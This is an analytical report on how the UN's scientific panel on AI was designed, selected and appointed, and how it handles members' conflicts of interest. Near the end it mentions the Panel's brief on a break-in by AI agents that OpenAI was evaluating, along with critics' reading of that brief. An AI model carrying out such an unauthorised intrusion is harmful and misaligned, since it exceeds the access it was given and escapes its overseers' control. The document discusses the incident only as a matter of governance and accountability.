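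The developing countries still had a good argument about the agenda. Scientists who choose their own questions tend to choose those they already work on. Tucker and colleagues asked why the preliminary report gives so much space to the most advanced models and to catastrophic risk, but covers the everyday harms of existing systems in less depth. Without questioning the members' integrity, they noted that the emphasis matches the research interests of some of the most prominent ones, and that the Panel had not explained how it ranked its topics. A plenary would have required someone to defend that ranking to governments. Without one, delegates can raise the matter at a briefing, but the Panel does not have to follow their advice.

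A panel can have agreed rules of procedure, however, without governments approving its reports. The Assembly could have adopted a few pages of rules on voting, dissent and review, or let a body like the Plenary on AI do so, without giving any state a say over the findings. That would have kept one of the main benefits of the IPCC model and taken very little time. The quarrel over government influence seems to have prevented it. Oweke wrote that governments could not agree on a fuller set of principles and adopted "a vague resolution out of political expediency".

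### Who writes the rules instead

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 requires the Panel to elect its co-chairs and allows it to have vice-chairs and working groups. The resolution does not specify how many members make a quorum, whether the Panel votes, what happens to a minority view, who replaces a member who resigns, or who should decide these matters.

Oweke thinks the job falls to the Panel's equivalent of a bureau, the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs. The co-chairs, Bengio from Canada and Ressa from the Philippines, satisfy the rule about developed and developing countries. The United Nations mentions no vice-chairs in its FAQ, and "up to three" allows the Panel to have none. If it has none, two people would write and enforce the rules for 40 members, most of whom, by Oweke's account, are unfamiliar with UN procedure and usually meet online.

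In practice the whole membership appears to have made the main choices. According to UN Transcripts, Bengio told the General Assembly in June that all the members had chosen the themes of the seven working groups together and had agreed unanimously to open every group's drafts and meetings to everyone. Each group has a volunteer facilitator, who keeps it on schedule but has no extra say in its decisions. All 40 members meet online every week.

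At their first in-person meeting, in Madrid in April, the members added a small editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group. It handles urgent editorial decisions and follows up on tasks that nobody has taken on. The group is the Panel's closest equivalent to the Advisory Body's steering committee, but its job is narrower and any member may attend.

These arrangements sound sensible for a group of strangers with a deadline less than five months away. But they are informal, and outsiders know of them mainly because Bengio described them in a speech. The United Kingdom had asked for more on the day of the appointments, when its representative urged the members to "agree between themselves" on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and then to make these procedures public.

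The Panel does not appear to have published any rules of procedure. When the preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, the menu on the Panel's website listed the report, the members, a timeline, an FAQ and a page of resources, but no rules or methods. A week later, Tucker and colleagues complained that the report did not explain how members decide its content when they disagree. They found only a remark that no member endorses every point.

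They asked the Panel to publish its method, including what counts as consensus and how it treats minority positions. This matters more for the Panel than for an ordinary expert committee because Ressa has said that the members moved towards the centre to reach agreement. Readers need to know whether a cautious sentence reflects weak evidence or objections from two or three members. A page on how the Panel records dissent would help a good deal, and the members could write it without needing permission.

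Tucker and colleagues also found it unclear whether states could filter the Panel's findings, as they can at the IPCC, and whether the Panel sets its own agenda. But the resolution contains no step at which governments approve a report, and the UN states in its FAQ that the findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". The Assembly fixed the broad subject and the yearly deadline, and Bengio's account suggests that the members chose the rest.

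### How permanent a "standing" panel is

UN officials call the Panel "standing", as did Ressa when she briefed the Assembly in June. The word is accurate in one respect, since the resolution sets no end date for the Panel and the three-year limit applies to its members. The Advisory Body had recommended a more explicitly temporary panel, which would initially run for three to five years.

In other respects the Panel is less permanent than "standing" suggests. All 40 members' terms end on 11 February 2029. The Assembly did not say whether members may serve again, and it asked the Secretary-General for one list of 40 names without mentioning a second. Unless governments act before that date, the Panel could continue to exist without any members.

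The co-facilitators had addressed this problem in the zero draft. Members could have renewed their terms once, and the first Expert Committee would have served only two years so that the experts and the advisers would not all leave together. Neither provision is in the UN General Assembly's second revision, and neither was restored later. Replacing every member at once would disrupt any scientific body, especially one whose working methods are mostly unwritten.

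Drafts up to the second revision provided that the Panel "shall be reviewed" in 2027. The third revision instead provided that the continuation of its terms of reference "may be considered and decided". The new wording makes a review optional, which probably pleased the Group of 77, since it had argued in March that the Panel needed no high-level review. But it also turns a discussion of the Panel's performance into a possible decision on whether the Panel continues.

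If the Assembly decides nothing in 2027, the most natural reading is that the Panel continues, because no other clause would end it. But a government that wanted to close the Panel could argue that its terms of reference need explicit renewal after the review. The wording does not rule that out, so the Panel's supporters would be wise to ask for a clear decision.

The Advisory Body would have let the Secretary-General decide, after a review, whether to extend the panel. That would have been quicker and would have spared the scientists a debate among 193 governments. It would also have made the panel depend on one official's interest in the subject, and Guterres, who pushed for it, leaves office at the end of 2026. The resolution gives the decision to the General Assembly, where the Panel has broader support, at least for now. In February 2026, 117 states voted to appoint its members, the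 United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine said it supported the Panel but objected to one Russian member.

Governments have therefore kept a blunter influence than the one they argued over in 2025. They cannot change the text of a report, but they can rewrite the Panel's terms or refuse to appoint new members. Scientists who want a second term, or want the Panel to last, may be careful about offending governments even though no plenary reviews their drafts. This effect is probably weak while most states support the Panel, and it would grow if the 2027 vote looked close.

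Governments could also use the review to reconsider the Panel's structure. Developing countries could ask again for a plenary, and other governments could instead offer written rules of procedure and staggered terms, which would fix the more pressing problems without affecting the Panel's independence. Delegates will have little evidence of how the present design performs, because the first annual report that members have had a full year to write is planned for the Global Dialogue in May 2027, four months before the review.

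## How members are nominated, selected and appointed

Governments kept the power to appoint the Panel's members, although they did not get a plenary. Under resolution 79/325, the Secretary-General publishes an open call, assesses the applicants against set criteria and recommends 40 of them to the General Assembly, which appoints them. The co-facilitators had proposed three other arrangements between February and May 2025, and delegations were still changing the rules on nominations in the last weeks before adoption.

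### The search for a selector

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI suggested nominating members of the recommended panel the way its own had been nominated, with some put forward by member states and others by themselves. Self-nomination lets in capable people whose governments don't know of them or prefer not to nominate them. A government that has nominated someone has some reason to pay attention to the panel's results. Guterres made the final choice of the Advisory Body's members in 2023 without a vote by governments.

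The co-facilitators seem to have wanted a check on whoever chose the members this time. Their elements paper for the United Nations proposed an open nomination process "overseen by a selection committee" but did not specify who would sit on it. Two weeks later, the Group of 77 said it "strongly rejects" the committee. The bloc considered it unnecessary because, under its own plan, governments would elect the bureau and the scientists would be selected through a "transparent, inclusive, and merit-based" process. It did not explain who would run that process.

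The zero draft of 19 March had no selection committee. According to ICC's copy of the draft, the Secretary-General would invite nominations from member states, other interested groups and recognised networks of AI experts before appointing the Expert Committee. ICC asked how the General Assembly would elect the 40 advisers and wanted individuals to be able to apply. It also wanted company scientists to be eligible, arguing that many advances in AI come from the private sector.

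In the first revision, of 15 May, the co-facilitators brought back the committee as an Independent Appointment Committee of 20 people, which would choose all 40 members of the Panel, according to CADE. Member states would nominate ten of the committee's members and the proposed Plenary on AI would elect them, while the Secretary-General would appoint the other ten. Governments would therefore not vote directly on the Panel's members.

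This arrangement would probably have protected the Panel's independence better than any other in the drafts. Neither the governments' ten selectors nor the Secretary-General's ten would have had a majority, and scientists would have been chosen by a committee that had compared the candidates. But it would have been slow, because governments would have had to set up the Plenary, elect ten selectors and wait for the committee to review applications before the Panel could start on a report due in July 2026. It also depended on the Plenary, so when the co-facilitators dropped that body on 4 June, there was nobody to elect half of the committee.

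The second revision contained the procedure that governments eventually adopted. The UN General Assembly would ask the Secretary-General for a "closed list" of 40 people for 40 seats, so delegates would have no extra names to choose from. Three weeks later, the co-facilitators removed the word "closed" but kept the number of names at 40.

### Late changes to the rules on candidates

With the procedure settled, the argument moved to a single paragraph on what the Secretary-General should weigh in drawing up the list.

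| Clause | Rev2, 4 June | Rev3, 24 June | Rev4, 17 July | Resolution, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominations from states | Due consideration | Due consideration | No mention | Due consideration |
| Other nominations | Due consideration | Due consideration | No mention | No mention |
| Members of one nationality | No limit | At most two | No limit | At most two |
| Members of one affiliation | No limit | No limit | At most two | At most two |
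| UN employees | No mention | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Varying levels of technological development | No mention | No mention | Taken into account | Taken into account |

"Due consideration" is a loose phrase that obliges the Secretary-General to take a government's candidate seriously but not to choose that person. In June the phrase covered nominations from states and from anyone else, so a ministry's candidate had the same standing as a university's. The UN General Assembly text of the fourth revision mentioned neither kind of nomination and instead would have had the Secretary-General take into account candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. The final text restored the mention of nominations from states but not from others, which on paper left governments in a slightly stronger position than in June.

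The co-facilitators had hoped to finish earlier. On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) called the fourth revision the "final draft" in their *Letter from the co-facilitators* and placed it under silence procedure until 1 p.m. the next day. Under this procedure, a text counts as agreed unless a delegation objects by the deadline. A delegation almost certainly objected, because a fifth revision, dated 1 August, is attached to the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025) of 19 August.

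The loss of state nominations may well have been one of the objections, since developing countries had from the start wanted a larger role for governments. It was probably not the only one. CADE considers the most significant change after the fourth revision to be that governments dropped the plan to negotiate a declaration from the clause on the Global Dialogue.

The limit on nationality was also dropped and then restored. The third revision allowed at most two members from any country but did not limit how many could come from a single company or university. The fourth capped each employer at two but had no nationality limit, so 20 institutions in one large country could in principle have filled the whole Panel. The UN General Assembly adopted both caps, so the 40 members must hold at least 20 nationalities.

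Together, the two limits would still allow all 40 members to come from one regional group. The UN's group of Western European and other states, which for elections also includes the United States, Canada and Australia, has 29 countries, and two people from each of 20 of them would satisfy both limits. Only the softer wording on geographical balance rules out such a list. The resolution reserves no seats for any region, though the zero draft would have done so for its advisers.

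UN employees cannot serve on the Panel, but no similar rule excludes people who work for a government or a company. The ban on UN employees is consistent with many governments' wish to keep rival UN agencies at a distance from the Panel.

### The open call of 2025

The call ran for just over five weeks. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* required candidates to fill in an online form and email a curriculum vitae of no more than three pages, both in English. Anyone who skipped either step was ineligible. Government nominees also had to apply this way, although a nomination could help their application.

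The call was for expertise in three broad areas. The first was AI itself, from machine learning and robotics to safety and alignment (making systems do what people intend). The second was the use of AI in fields such as health, climate research, farming and transport. The third was AI's effects on society and the economy, along with ethics, standards and international law.

Members serve a three-year term without pay. That suits academics and company researchers whose employers will release them for a weekly meeting, but it is much harder for freelance experts and people at small charities. The English-only application form is a smaller obstacle, since the Panel would need a common working language anyway, but it probably deterred some good applicants in French-speaking Africa and Latin America.

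The UN received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, or about 65 applications for each of the 40 seats. According to the UN's FAQ, reviewers first assessed all candidates on their expertise. The UN then identified 40 candidates by considering expertise, the range of disciplines, geography, gender, the inclusion of developing countries, and nominations from member states.

In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres described an "independent review" by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's education and science agency UNESCO, and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The review was independent of governments and companies, but hardly of the UN, because all three bodies belong to the UN system and the last is part of Guterres's own Secretariat.

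This matters because the criteria leave the reviewers so much discretion. The pool of 2,600 surely included several hundred people with outstanding expertise, and many different groups of 40 would have been balanced by region and gender. The UN lists its criteria in the FAQ but doesn't explain how the reviewers weighed them against each other. A selection committee could have supervised that choice, or at least explained it. Without one, rejected candidates and sceptical governments have to trust the Secretariat.

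### Who the 40 members are

The Panel has 19 women and 21 men, and its members hold 37 nationalities, far more than the 20 that the limit requires. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members* page. The members are less evenly spread across the UN's five regional groups.

| Regional group | Member states | Panel members |
|---|---|---|
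| Africa | 54 | 8 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 10 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 |
| Western Europe and others, with the United States | 29 | 15 |

Western countries have about one member for every two states, while Africa has one for every seven and Latin America one for every eight. An equal division, like the one in the zero draft, would have given each region eight seats. Africa has eight, but the West has fifteen, mostly at the expense of Eastern Europe and Latin America.

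Nineteen of the 40 members come from the Group of 77 and China, a bloc that makes up more than two thirds of UN member states. That share is low for a body meant to represent the world, but high for AI research, which a few rich countries and China dominate. The bloc did not complain, and in its statement on the day of the vote it recognised the Secretary-General's efforts to ensure "broad geographical representation".

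Members' nationalities also don't show where they work. Seven of the 19 members from developing countries hold posts at universities in Europe or North America. They include half of the African members: Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal teaches at Princeton, Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt at ETH Zürich, Rita Orji of Nigeria at Dalhousie University in Canada, and Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso at the University of Luxembourg. Some keep strong ties at home. Bissyandé, for example, co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. Still, a researcher in New Jersey may not know first-hand what a health ministry in Dakar can afford, and the resolution calls for balance without specifying whether nationality alone is enough.

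Only two Panel members are US nationals, but eight hold posts at American universities, including the co-chair Maria Ressa at Columbia. Princeton and ETH Zürich each have two members, the most that the cap on affiliation allows.

By a count of the official biographies, about two thirds of the members (27) are mainly university academics. Seven work mainly or largely for companies. The remaining six include the chief AI officer of a global health organisation, researchers at public institutes in Australia, Singapore and China, and Ressa. The biography of Haitao Song, a Chinese member, names no employer, so readers cannot check the affiliation limit from the list.

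Most members are computer scientists. The Panel also has a philosopher of technology, two physicists, a trained physician, a former chief economist of a Singaporean investment fund and a scholar of children's rights online. That is a reasonable spread for 40 people, but it includes little economics given how much governments want to know about jobs. None of the biographies mentions international law, which the call had listed. Many are only a sentence long, though, so some members may know more about these subjects than their biographies show.

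Several members also advise governments. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Andrei Neznamov chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. The official page does not show which members governments nominated. Adding one column with this information would help readers judge how much "due consideration" affected the selection.

### The vote of 12 February 2026

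Guterres announced his list only eight days before the Assembly took it up. The United States requested a recorded vote, in which the UN notes how each country votes. Of the 193 member states, 117 voted in favour, 2 voted against, 2 abstained and 72 recorded no vote.

The 72 states that did not vote cannot be counted as opponents. A state that wants to signal doubt can abstain, as two did, and small missions often miss votes because they cannot cover every meeting. Some states may have lost their vote under Article 19 of the UN Charter, which applies to countries that owe two full years of contributions. At the same meeting, delegates took note of payments by Ghana, Togo and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines to reduce their arrears. Still, the yes votes came from 61% of the membership, so supporters can claim a clear majority but well short of universal support.

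The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, objected to the Panel "as currently constituted" and cited national sovereignty, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to stay out of technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. She added that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate" (Desmarais, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, 2026). None of these objections concerned the candidates, and the United States already had as many nationals on the list as the rules allow.

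The Panel cannot dictate anything, because it reviews research and may not prescribe policy. The objection is more plausible as a prediction about how the Panel's findings will be used. Governments that want international rules on AI will cite the findings to support them, and the UN's leadership wants such rules, as Guterres showed when he asked for a multilateral framework nine months later. An American official who opposes such rules therefore has a reason to oppose the evidence-gathering too, although the same evidence could also persuade governments that a proposed rule is unnecessary.

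Most delegates who replied did not directly address the argument about sovereignty. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the vote and defended developing countries' right to help shape AI governance. Spain's delegate, who also spoke for Costa Rica, came closest to an answer, arguing that AI demands "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". Cyprus, speaking for the European Union and 15 other countries, called on the members to protect the Panel's independence. Mexico praised the "solid balance" of the list and regretted that a state had asked for a vote on it as a whole. China and Iran asked for more attention to developing countries. Russia and China both voted in favour.

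Ukraine's delegate supported the Panel, and Cyprus had spoken on Ukraine's behalf as well, but he had "serious reservations" about one person, the expert nominated by Russia. He said this expert had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and so a possible conflict of interest. The only Russian on the list is Neznamov, managing director of a "human-centric AI" unit at Sberbank. According to United Nations coverage, the delegate described him as "managing" the bank. That overstates his job, but the concern about his ties to the Russian state would be much the same with the correct title.

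The UN had expected some such friction. When the list came out, its technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, told UN News that scientists from across the world had worked together on international problems even during the Cold War. The comparison is partly fair, but it does little to reassure a country at war with the state that nominated one of the members.

Paraguay, which voted against, and Tunisia, which abstained, do not appear among the speakers in the UN's account of the meeting.

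### Why the resolution had passed without a vote

Six months earlier, on 26 August 2025, the United States had let resolution 79/325 through, though it was willing to stand alone on another text at the same meeting. It forced a vote on cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The same source reports no American objection to the text on AI.

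This was probably partly because the negotiators had removed most of what a sceptical government would want to oppose. The Panel could not recommend policies or study military AI, and the UN had to support it from existing resources. The Dialogue would no longer lead to a negotiated declaration. Each of the main blocs could also claim a gain. The European Union had made the Panel's scientific independence a priority and was pleased with the result. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77, noted the "considerable flexibility" the group's members had shown but urged everyone to support the outcome.

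The resolution also contained no names. Ukraine could hardly object in August 2025 to a Russian member whom nobody had yet proposed, and a government that disliked the whole idea could wait to see whether the Panel would ever meet. By February there was a list of names, and voting against it was the last easy way to object before the work began. It is less clear why the United States objected then but not in August. Its position may have hardened over the winter, or it may have thought the resolution too weak to be worth a fight.

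At the time, observers gave the consensus more weight. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025) presented it as proof of "broad support from the international community". Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, were struck that states had agreed at all when consensus was so elusive. The 117 votes later confirmed that support was broad, though it did not include the United States.

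### What a vote on the whole list does

The vote was a mixed result for the Panel's legitimacy, though probably a better one than it looked. The members cannot claim that every government accepted them, but they have a recorded majority that includes China, Russia and the European allies of the United States, which is firmer evidence of support than adoption without a vote would have been. The vote also showed that one powerful state could not stop the appointments. If the Assembly had insisted on consensus, the United States could have blocked the Panel itself, and Ukraine could have blocked its membership.

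Voting on a list also protects the members better than voting on individuals would. In a contest for single seats, a government could easily target a scientist who had criticised it, and a journalist who campaigns for press freedom might well have lost. Because the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, no member had to ask delegations for votes, and none owes the seat to a deal between delegations.

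Governments cannot reject an individual candidate. Ukraine objected to one, but could act on its objection only by withholding support from all 40. The resolution does not provide for removing a name, or for the Secretary-General to replace one after a well-founded complaint. Governments also had only eight days between the announcement and the vote to look into candidates' backgrounds. Most of the power over membership therefore lies with the Secretary-General and the UN officials who review the applications, at a stage that outsiders cannot see.

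Publishing the next list earlier, a month or two before the vote, would let governments and researchers raise concerns about individuals while there was still time to replace them. The Secretary-General could answer those concerns in writing and keep the final say over the list, so that one government could not remove a scientist just because it disliked them.

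## Conflicts of interest and ties to AI companies

To object to a candidate in February 2026, a delegate would have needed to know who paid the candidate and which companies the candidate had a stake in. Resolution 79/325 required candidates to give the UN this kind of information, but the General Assembly did not ask the UN to pass it on. The Panel does not appear to have published its members' declarations since.

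The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) defines conflicts of interest broadly. They can include "financial, professional and personal interests that may affect impartiality or independence". A salary from an AI company or shares in one are financial interests. A scientist whose grants depend on governments taking a certain risk seriously has a professional interest in that risk. Having such an interest is not misconduct, and most experienced experts have a few.

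### Disclosure without a referee

The Assembly required panel members to disclose their interests, both at nomination and throughout their service, which lets colleagues and readers take those interests into account. It made no rule on when a member must step aside from a particular decision. It barred only UN employees from joining, so company staff may serve.

Disclosure does little unless someone reads the declarations and can act on them. Candidates had to include a declaration in their nominations, so the UN officials who reviewed the applications could take it into account. Members must keep disclosing their interests after appointment, but the Assembly did not specify who receives an updated declaration or what should happen if, say, a member joins a company's advisory board. It wanted donations to the Panel to be public "in the interest of full transparency" but used no similar wording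 for members' interests. Privacy may be the reason, since a declaration can reveal someone's savings or a spouse's job.

In its FAQ, the United Nations says that the disclosure requirement and the members' service in a personal capacity keep the Panel's advice impartial. Guterres, in *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, promised that members would serve "independent of any government, company, or institution". A month later he told the Panel's first meeting that conflict-of-interest safeguards would underpin its independence, according to the UN text of his remarks. The word "safeguards" overstates what a duty to disclose provides, and a member who serves in a personal capacity may still depend on an employer for her salary.

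### From "encourages" to "requires"

In *Governing AI for Humanity*, the Advisory Body worried that companies' money was shaping AI research, but the report's paragraphs on the recommended panel contain no disclosure rule. Those paragraphs were an outline, and the Advisory Body may have expected someone else to fill in such details.

The co-facilitators' zero draft of March 2025 provided for candidates to disclose their interests at nomination. ARTICLE 19 and its co-signatories welcomed this but wanted "concrete strong safeguards to prevent corporate capture". In particular, they asked that members of both committees proposed in the draft continue to disclose their interests after appointment. Researchers in this field often move between universities and companies, so a single declaration soon goes out of date.

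They got continuing disclosure in the second revision, but in a weaker form. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* of 4 June only "encourages" candidates to disclose. That was a poor way to find conflicts, because the candidates with the most awkward interests have the most reason not to disclose them. Three weeks later, in the third revision, the co-facilitators changed the verb to "requires", and that wording remained in the resolution.

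The third revision also narrowed the duty. The June text covered all "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts, but the co-facilitators deleted those adjectives. The phrase "may affect impartiality" still covers potential conflicts, but it may not cover perceived ones, where an outsider could reasonably suspect bias even though the expert's judgement is sound. The deletion may have been necessary to make the rule compulsory, since nobody can list everything that a stranger might find suspicious. But the panel needs the trust of 193 governments, so it has good reason to care about appearances.

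Another weakness of the final wording is that candidates decide for themselves what counts as a conflict, because they must disclose their conflicts rather than all their relevant interests. A candidate who sincerely believes that a research grant from a technology company does not affect their judgement could leave it out.

### The members' company ties

Oweke counts four of the 40 members with primary positions at large American technology companies, and he notes that some of these firms have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. The members' biographies on the United Nations website confirm his count and also show ties to smaller companies and to companies outside the United States.

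| Member | Company tie | Other post listed |
|---|---|---|
| Joëlle Barral, France | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind | None |
| Maximilian Nickel, Germany | Research director at Meta | None |
| Silvio Savarese, Italy | Chief scientist of Salesforce | Professor at Stanford |
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, Ethiopia | Leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya | None |
| Andrei Neznamov, Russia | Managing director at Sberbank | Chairs a national AI ethics commission |
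| Román Orús, Spain | Co-founder and chief scientific officer of Multiverse Computing | Professor of physics |
| Awa Bousso Dramé, Cabo Verde | Chief executive of CoastGIS | None |
| Tuka Alhanai, United Arab Emirates | Founding partner of Ghamut, an AI services firm | Leads research at NYU Abu Dhabi |
| Vukosi Marivate, South Africa | Co-founder of Lelapa AI | Professor at Pretoria |
| Piotr Sankowski, Poland | Co-founder of MIM Solutions | Directs a research institute |
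| Jian Wang, China | Founder of Alibaba Cloud | Directs Zhejiang Lab |

Some of these ties are more serious than others. A research director at Meta works for a company whose models the Panel assesses. Dramé's biography describes her as an AI scientist who advises governments, and the Panel's findings are unlikely to affect her company much. Wang now runs a laboratory, and his biography does not show whether he still has a financial stake in Alibaba.

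The biographies also can't replace declarations of interest, because they only list posts in a few lines and leave out shares, consulting fees and research grants. Leaving out grants may matter most, because industry pays for so much AI research. Oweke argues that this money skews the field towards commercial applications and away from studying AI's effects on society. Professors who have never worked for a company may still rely on one for computing power or their students' salaries, so counting employees probably understates industry's influence on the Panel.

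Professional interests can also favour emphasising AI's risks. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, and such organisations tend to attract more money when governments worry about the risks. The resolution's definition of a conflict of interest covers his position as well as Nickel's, though this is no reason to doubt his science.

### What governments asked in June 2026

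The European Union raised conflicts of interest at the Panel's first briefing to the General Assembly. According to UN Transcripts, its delegate said that many members had affiliations with large technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes, and asked how the Panel managed potential conflicts in practice. The delegate also asked about safeguards to keep members' employers out of the Panel's internal deliberations, and how the Panel would avoid bias when it consulted outside experts informally.

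Developing countries had similar worries. The Group of 77 and China asked how the Panel would avoid conflicts of interest while taking in regional perspectives. Pakistan wanted safeguards because large companies play such a big part in AI research and infrastructure. Uganda supported the co-chairs' "focus on managing conflict of interest disclosures" and urged the Panel not to let "national or commercial monopolies" sway it.

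Ressa had conceded in her opening speech that members had felt the pull of governments and of "a heavily industry-funded field". Nearly three hours into the meeting, she said she trusted the Panel's independence because of its mix of members and their service as individuals. She added that members drafted collectively, so any of them could challenge wording, add evidence or put on record that they could not support a passage. She also said the Panel would keep engaging with every region.

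Collective drafting makes it hard for a member to insert a sentence that flatters their employer, because they would have to get it past 39 colleagues, several of whom study the harms of AI. It protects less well against a member who wants to soften a critical sentence, since they can do that by objecting to it for long enough.

Neither co-chair described a procedure for handling conflicts of interest. Bengio discussed AI agents and cyberattacks in his closing answers. The European Union planned to send a longer list of questions in writing, so the Panel may have given a fuller reply privately.

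The question about employers was also awkward because every working group's drafts are open to the whole Panel, so an employee of a large developer can read unpublished criticism of that company or its rivals. The Panel could keep the drafts open but forbid members to share them with employers. It may already have such a rule, and if so, publishing it would be an easy way to answer part of the European Union's question.

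### An allegation about funders

On 25 September 2026 the British news outlet Byline Times published an article that extended the issue from employers to donors. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) alleges that the Panel has "close ties to donors who financed the AI giants they have assessed". The headline identifies those companies as OpenAI and Anthropic, and presents the UN as having acknowledged conflicts after the outlet exposed them. The article came out four days after the Panel's brief on the break-in by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating.

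The official biographies are not enough to confirm or refute the claim about funders. No other outlet appears to have confirmed it, and the UN does not appear to have issued a public statement about it. For now, both the alleged ties and the UN's reported acknowledgement come from one outlet's account. The four members' jobs at American technology companies, by contrast, are on the public record.

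How much such ties would matter depends on how the member is connected to the money. Some wealthy donors who backed OpenAI or Anthropic in their early years also fund AI safety research, including work that embarrasses both companies. A scientist with a grant from one of these donors has a reason to please the donor, but not necessarily to make OpenAI look good. A donor who still owns shares in a company is a bigger concern than one who gave to OpenAI when it was only a charity.

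The word "acknowledges" could also mislead. The resolution uses "conflicts of interest" for what members must disclose, so an official who confirmed that members had disclosed some would be saying that they had followed the rule, not that an interest had distorted a finding. A public register of interests would let readers check claims like Ahmed's, and without one the Panel's defenders have little evidence to cite.

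If an interest did influence the Panel, it would probably show in the Panel's emphasis rather than in false statements. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, criticise the September brief for its emphasis. They argue that the Panel moved blame away from the company by treating a failure of corporate oversight as a technical failure of the model, and that it gave legal liability too little weight. They also object to the Panel's "structural opacity".

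Tucker and colleagues' reading of the Panel's emphasis is fair, but it is weak evidence of a conflict of interest. The Panel attributed the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment", which people favouring OpenAI would be unlikely to write. It also discussed civil liability and using insurance to encourage safer conduct. A simpler explanation is that several members have worked on the control of AI systems for years and wrote about what they know. In their July article on the preliminary report, Tucker and colleagues wrote that the lack of declarations was "not evidence of capture".

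### Whether the Panel needs company scientists

The simplest remedy would be to exclude people who work for AI companies. In May 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* recommended an expert committee of scientists with "no direct ties to either industry or government". The usual objection is that such a panel would know too little about the most advanced systems. The Panel found that only a handful of actors have trained frontier models, the most capable AI systems (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, preliminary report), and much of what they learn never appears in a journal.

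The objection is weaker than it sounds. Company scientists usually owe their employers confidentiality, so they cannot bring unpublished results to the Panel, whose job is to assess existing research anyway. They can offer judgement, such as knowing which published test scores mean little or how a developer is likely to cut corners. That is valuable, but the Panel can get some of it by consulting outside experts informally, which the resolution allows. According to a summary by Citizen Portal, a UN official told reporters in February 2026 that the Panel would exchange views with private research laboratories under conflict-of-interest safeguards.

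Company insiders also seem useful but not essential to the Panel. No current member's biography mentions a post at OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the leading developers, yet the Panel wrote a detailed brief on an incident at OpenAI.

However, exclusion would remove Tadesse, one of only eight African members, who develops AI tools in Kenya with governments and charities. A strict ban on industry ties would also exclude Marivate, who co-founded an AI company in South Africa, and possibly any professor with a corporate grant. Industry funds so much of the field that the remaining pool would be small and would probably favour rich countries, whose governments can afford to pay for research themselves.

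Companies would still influence the evidence available to a panel made up entirely of independent academics, because that panel would face much the same shortage of independent data. Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel criticised developers for testing their own products, then based many of its claims about capabilities on figures from developers or people close to them.

Recusal would be a better answer. Barral could help write about AI in medicine, her own field, and leave passages on Google's safety record to others. The Panel has 40 members, so it could usually do without one or two of them on a given passage. The rule should also cover members who work for a company's investors or competitors. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, while Google and Meta compete with it, so employees of all three have some interest, though not the same one, in how the Panel describes an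 OpenAI accident.

### How the IPCC and others handle it

Tucker and colleagues compare how three international bodies handle declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

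The IPCC is therefore not a model of openness, but unlike the Panel, it assigns someone to read the declarations. This may do more good than publication alone, because a committee can ask follow-up questions and spot a conflict the member missed. Few outside readers have the time or information to do that.

Tucker and colleagues propose published declarations for every member, a standing committee, recusal rules and attention to balance within writing teams. They prefer full publication because the Panel itself warns about the concentration of power in a few companies. The case for publishing members' employers, large shareholdings and research funders is strong. Details about relatives could stay with the committee, as they have little value to the public and publishing them might deter good candidates.

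At the end of their July article, Tucker and colleagues disclosed that Dignum had served on the Advisory Body and named the main funders of their laboratory. An editor's note added that the outlet had received money from the Omidyar Network, which also supports the Panel. These few lines give more information about the authors' funding than the Panel appears to have published about its 40 members' funding.

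It is harder to decide who should sit on the committee. UN officials would be a poor choice, because the UN promises in its FAQ that the secretariat does not direct the Panel's scientific work, and ordering a member off a chapter would come close to doing so. The Panel's members could elect a few of their own, but they would be judging people they know well. Ressa told the Assembly that the members had begun as strangers and were "coming out as friends". A committee with a majority of outsiders, perhaps retired scientists without ties to AI companies, would avoid both problems. It could also examine complaints from governments, such as Ukraine's about the expert whom Russia nominated.

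## What the panel publishes, how often and how it is written

If a member's interests influenced the Panel's work, the effect would reach governments through its publications. The members wrote the preliminary report in a few months, and nobody outside the Panel and its support staff appears to have reviewed it before publication.

### Fewer regular papers than the Advisory Body wanted

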